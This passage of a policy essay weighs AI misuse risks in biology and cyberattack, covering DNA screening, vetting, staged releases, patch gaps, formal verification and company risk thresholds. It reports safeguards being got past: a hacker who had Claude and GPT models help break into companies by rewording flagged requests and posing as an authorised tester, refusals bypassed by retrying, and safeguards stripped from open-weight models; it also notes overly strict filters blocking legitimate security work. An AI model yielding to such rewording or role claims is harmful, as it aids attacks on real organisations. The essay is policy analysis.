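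Filters and vetting do little about specialised AI tools for biology, because most are already free for anyone to download, according to Moulange. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* proposes managed access and built-in screening for tools that design biological molecules. These measures could cover future tools, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biology models, but reporting a model to the government does not restrict who can download it.

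DNA synthesis screening works whichever AI model an attacker used, if any. That makes it the best suited of the biological measures, provided that nearly every supplier takes part. If 19 out of 20 suppliers check their orders, an attacker who finds the twentieth can still avoid screening. The Belfer Center lists weak providers among the gaps in biological defence.

US rules leave this gap open because screening is still voluntary for buyers without federal funding. Moulange said that the United States already required screening for federally funded research. That condition comes from the 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so it is unclear how firmly funding agencies still apply it. Moulange cited a CLTR analysis that found compulsory screening would be worth its cost to Britain even if no other country did the same. A planned EU law on biotechnology includes compulsory screening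 as an option.

If an attacker got past all these barriers, the damage would depend on how quickly health authorities noticed. The Belfer Center warns that they often detect an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, and suggests monitoring wastewater and air. Moulange is most hopeful about defences of this kind and about vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. Several of these vaccines are in mid- or late-stage trials. All these defences would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger.

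### Why filters suit cyberattack less well

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave vague, unskilled instructions and claimed to be an authorised tester. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got help by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing more about the user.

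A stricter filter has the opposite problem of blocking legitimate security work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, two security specialists writing for SANS, a training organisation, tried it in their field and "rapidly hit a wall" because of its restrictions.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in a program, and 20 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone stops the 20 but turns away 980 defenders, while accepting any plausible explanation helps the defenders and nearly all of the criminals. A better classifier cannot fully solve this, because the request does not show who owns the program or whether the owner has agreed.

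Vetting supplies some of the missing information, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their strongest hacking tools through access schemes. An article in Lawfare calls this strategy differential access, meaning access that favours defenders. It compares Anthropic's small group of early users with OpenAI's plan for wider access in tiers, and argues that neither company has a concrete strategy for helping the organisations that need help most. The criticism is fair, because a small hospital with no security staff gains little from permission to use a powerful model.

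### Wide access or a head start

Joshua Saxe argued against restriction in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, written after the US government's order of June 2026. Saxe, who has worked in security for many years, wrote that when his employers hired people to test their defences, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. Attackers could already get in when they chose to. He argued that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, AI would by then have caused a surge in breaches, and it had not.

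Saxe thinks defenders have far more to gain because they have more work than they can do. He hopes that every human security engineer might one day direct a hundred AI agents that find and fix weaknesses. Building such systems would take a lot of experimenting by security teams, students and hobbyists, who would need to be allowed to use the models. He also pointed to earlier disputes over encryption and hacking tools such as Metasploit, in which people raised the same fears and openness turned out to be the right choice.

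The attacks of autumn 2026 support one part of this argument and weaken another. The NCSC found that attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, which fits Saxe's claim that they did not need more zero-days. But the number of attacks rose anyway, because AI had removed a different limit, the skilled labour an attack takes. The comparison with older tools is also imperfect, because Metasploit needed a user who knew what to do with it, whereas the hacker in Uren's account largely left that to the model. Saxe wrote that he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

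Supporters of staged release want defenders to have a new model first. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. A columnist in SC Media approved, arguing that attackers want any model that shortens their preparations or gives a moderately skilled person a better chance. The columnist cited the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox as an example.

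Firefox is close to an ideal case, because one organisation maintains the browser and can send updates directly to its users. Health care is at the other extreme, taking an average of 491 days to patch a flaw. A six-month head start would cover little more than a third of that time. Staging also keeps the tools from most defenders while it lasts. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* warns that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait, the longer they stay exposed.

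Giving the makers of widely used software a short head start, followed by broad access, would therefore keep most of the benefit of staging with fewer drawbacks. Anthropic came close to this with the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but Fable 5 passed questions about hacking to an older model. Saxe also objects to that practice because it leaves ordinary defenders with the weaker tool.

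Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, has slightly changed his mind about how much restriction achieved. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical flaws in common software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The announcements are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who find and fix more flaws also announce more of them.

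### Patches and proofs

Even a promptly written fix can help an attacker, because open-source projects often publish fixes in their code before users receive the update. Lee (2026) tested this on Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, before the updates shipped. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

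As Lambert pointed out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website and then do something useful with the access. But the test shows why finding flaws faster is not enough. If a project publishes 100 fixes a month, attackers have about 100 described flaws to work on at any time when the fixes take four weeks to reach users, and about 25 when they take one week.

A more lasting defence is to write software without such flaws. Fuzzing and similar tests can reveal flaws but cannot prove that none remain. For a program that reads files of up to 64 megabytes, the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input.

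Proofs of this kind used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

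The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into these libraries. Each shows that the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input below 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to a mathematical model of a Linux system on RISC-V, a type of chip that few personal computers use. A program that never crashes can still send private records to the wrong person. Proofs also would not have stopped attackers from using forgotten passwords in autumn 2026.

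Within those limits, proofs suit cyber defence unusually well. Attackers can learn where a flaw was from a published fix, but a proof that a flaw does not exist gives them nothing to exploit. The proof also holds whichever AI model the attacker has, much as a DNA supplier's check works whichever chatbot the customer consulted.

### How long closed models stay ahead

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the value of the safeguards on a company's closed model depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same work.

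In cyberattack capability, open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened between summer and autumn.

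The open-weight models are also cheap to run. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

Uren concluded that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to attack. AISI concluded, more mildly, that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. They differ mainly on whether defenders will use that time. Six months is long enough for a browser maker to search its code with a new model, but much too short for a country to replace old hospital computers.

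AISI warned readers not to apply its figures to other abilities, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that safeguards on open-weight models are just as fragile in biology. Developers can instead train a model without dangerous biological data. Moulange said that putting the knowledge back currently takes hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but he expects the effective computing power a dollar buys to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $300,000 today would cost $3,000 in two years. He proposes giving specialists 12 months to build the best safeguards they can for open-weight models, and moving the money elsewhere if they fail.

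If a company loses control of a capable hacking model, an attacker can start work immediately, while someone who gets a capable biology model still faces the physical barriers. But those barriers take years to strengthen, and a company that holds back a biology model for six months achieves little unless governments use the time to make DNA screening compulsory.

### Novices, specialists and states

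Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson wrote that biological safeguards target the wrong attacker, because AI companies and their advisers pay too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and organised groups. They also objected to treating a pandemic virus as a stand-in for every weapon. Making a chemical weapon or a bomb involves different steps, so a model could be safe for one weapon and dangerous for another, and companies need to test for each separately.

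In a related argument about skill, Moulange and his colleagues divided attackers into five types, from novices to highly capable groups, and judged that AI helps those in the middle most. A complete beginner may fail whatever advice they get, while a well-equipped state laboratory may succeed without any. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a doctoral student's from 10 to 30 percent and a state laboratory's from 90 to 93 percent. The doctoral student gains 20 percentage points, far more than the other two.

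He cited Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help on tasks relevant to weapons, and Claude Opus 4 gave them meaningful help. With Claude Opus 4.5, they came close to the level that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. The trials used only test tasks, but the trend is clearer than anything yet found for novices.

Moulange thinks novices have dominated the tests partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit. He is still glad that someone measures how much AI helps them, so long as this does not crowd out tests with experts. A better reason to test novices is that there are so many of them. In a country with 20,000 specialists and a million people with basic scientific training, if AI enabled an extra 0.1 percent of the larger group to make a weapon, 1,000 more people could make one. AI would have to enable an extra 5 percent of the specialists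 to have the same effect. However, no affordable trial could detect a change of 0.1 percent.

Company policies are broader than the critics suggest, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers. Anthropic's policy at the time had a higher threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and OpenAI's has one for helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Microsoft's and Meta's also distinguish between levels of skill. But safeguards first take effect at the lower thresholds, which at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with basic training, so the critics are right about which attacker determined when safeguards began.

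The same bias affects cyber policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that company policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss the most capable hacking groups. Yet a state-sponsored group linked to China ran the cyber operation that Anthropic detected in 2025.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni doubts the biological threat from both lone attackers and states. He argues that an angry loner would find a gun much easier to use than a pathogen, and that states with weapons programmes already have agents that work. He would rather spend money on intelligence work and laboratory security. He also asks why a state would need AI, which is a good challenge to anyone who predicts exotic new weapons. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI could speed up a state's work, since Anthropic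 found state-funded scientists using Claude to save time on work they could already do.

For states, his preferred measures also make more sense than a chatbot's refusals, because a government can train its own model or run an open-weight one. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which people with security clearances combine secret intelligence with AI companies' records of suspicious use. Mauroni doubts that this will happen, but it would address a weakness in the current arrangement. Companies don't know a state's intentions, and intelligence agencies can't see what its scientists ask a chatbot.

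### Company thresholds since 2023

Most companies have given cyberattack more weight in their policies since 2023, with Anthropic the main exception. The table lists the lowest threshold that requires strong safeguards, or the closest equivalent, in the policy versions in force between 2025 and early 2026.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important flaws |
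| Google DeepMind | Help to people with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Meaningful help to low- or medium-skilled attackers with highly destructive attacks |
| Meta | Spreading known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network |
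| xAI | Has thresholds | None |
| Anthropic | Help with making and using weapons | None |

These thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's. The terms "meaningful" and "severe" also leave each company a good deal of discretion.

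Other developers had done less about cyber risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that xAI relied on a basic policy of refusals and planned to add thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but set no thresholds.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its first report on applying these policies to a single danger, cyberattack. The Forum stated that every member's policy named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. That same month Anthropic, a member, dropped cyber from its policy. In the previous version, Anthropic had described the abilities that worried it, such as finding chains of zero-days, but said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It had not settled either when it removed cyber. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance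 Framework does describe levels of cyber risk.

Anthropic's reasoning is odd given the evidence. Anterola and colleagues could roughly estimate a dollar threshold for cyber, although many of their inputs were guesses. For biology, they found too little evidence to defend any number. Anthropic therefore kept a threshold for the danger that is harder to measure and gave up on one for the danger that is easier to measure. That is defensible if the threshold is a precaution against a catastrophe, but then uncertainty cannot be the reason for leaving cyber out.

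### If cyberattack had carried more weight in 2023

Governments and companies were already doing some of what a greater emphasis on cyberattack would have brought. The table sets out six plausible measures.

| Measure | What existed anyway | Likely difference by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of AI hacking | AISI had tracked the ability since 2023 | Small |
| Research on AI that repairs software | DARPA's contest began in August 2023 | Small |
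| A lasting cyber threshold at Anthropic | The 2023 policy had one; Anthropic weakened it in 2024 | Safeguards ready sooner, and a rule to apply in a dispute |
| Compulsory reporting of hacking tests | The 2023 order required it until January 2025 | None, unless Congress had made it law |
| Paid staff to repair open-source software | Volunteers and some private grants | Many more flaws patched |
| Stronger security rules for hospitals and utilities | Guidelines and some rules for particular industries | Possibly far fewer break-ins |

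A lasting threshold would not have changed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026, since the company made that decision without one. But if a threshold had made Anthropic start work on safeguards in 2024, the company might have been able to release a protected version sooner. The government could also have judged the Amazon bypass in June against a written standard, though it would not have had to.

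Money for repairs would probably have made a larger difference. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious by 22 May, and reviewers agreed with the rating in 62.4 percent of the cases they checked. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the flaws are serious. Patching one took two weeks on average, so a full-time programmer might patch 26 a year. Patching all 3,900 would take 150 person-years, or $30 million at $200,000 a year for each programmer. The true cost could be lower, because the two weeks include waiting time. But a newcomer needs months to learn a large program well enough to repair it safely, so governments would have had to start hiring well before Mythos arrived.

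Better security in ordinary organisations could have prevented the most harm, because the NCSC judged that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. But a different ranking of the two risks in AI policy was least likely to bring about this measure. Hospitals were slow to install patches long before chatbots existed, mainly because of problems such as old equipment and tight budgets, and more text about AI in an executive order would not have funded new equipment.

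The six measures would have left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit, but none would have kept capable open-weight models from them, since Chinese companies developed the leading models.

More work on cyber might have delayed some work on biology at Anthropic, which was building its tests one danger at a time. But governments could have repaired software and secured hospitals without taking anyone away from biological defence, because those jobs would have used different people and budgets.
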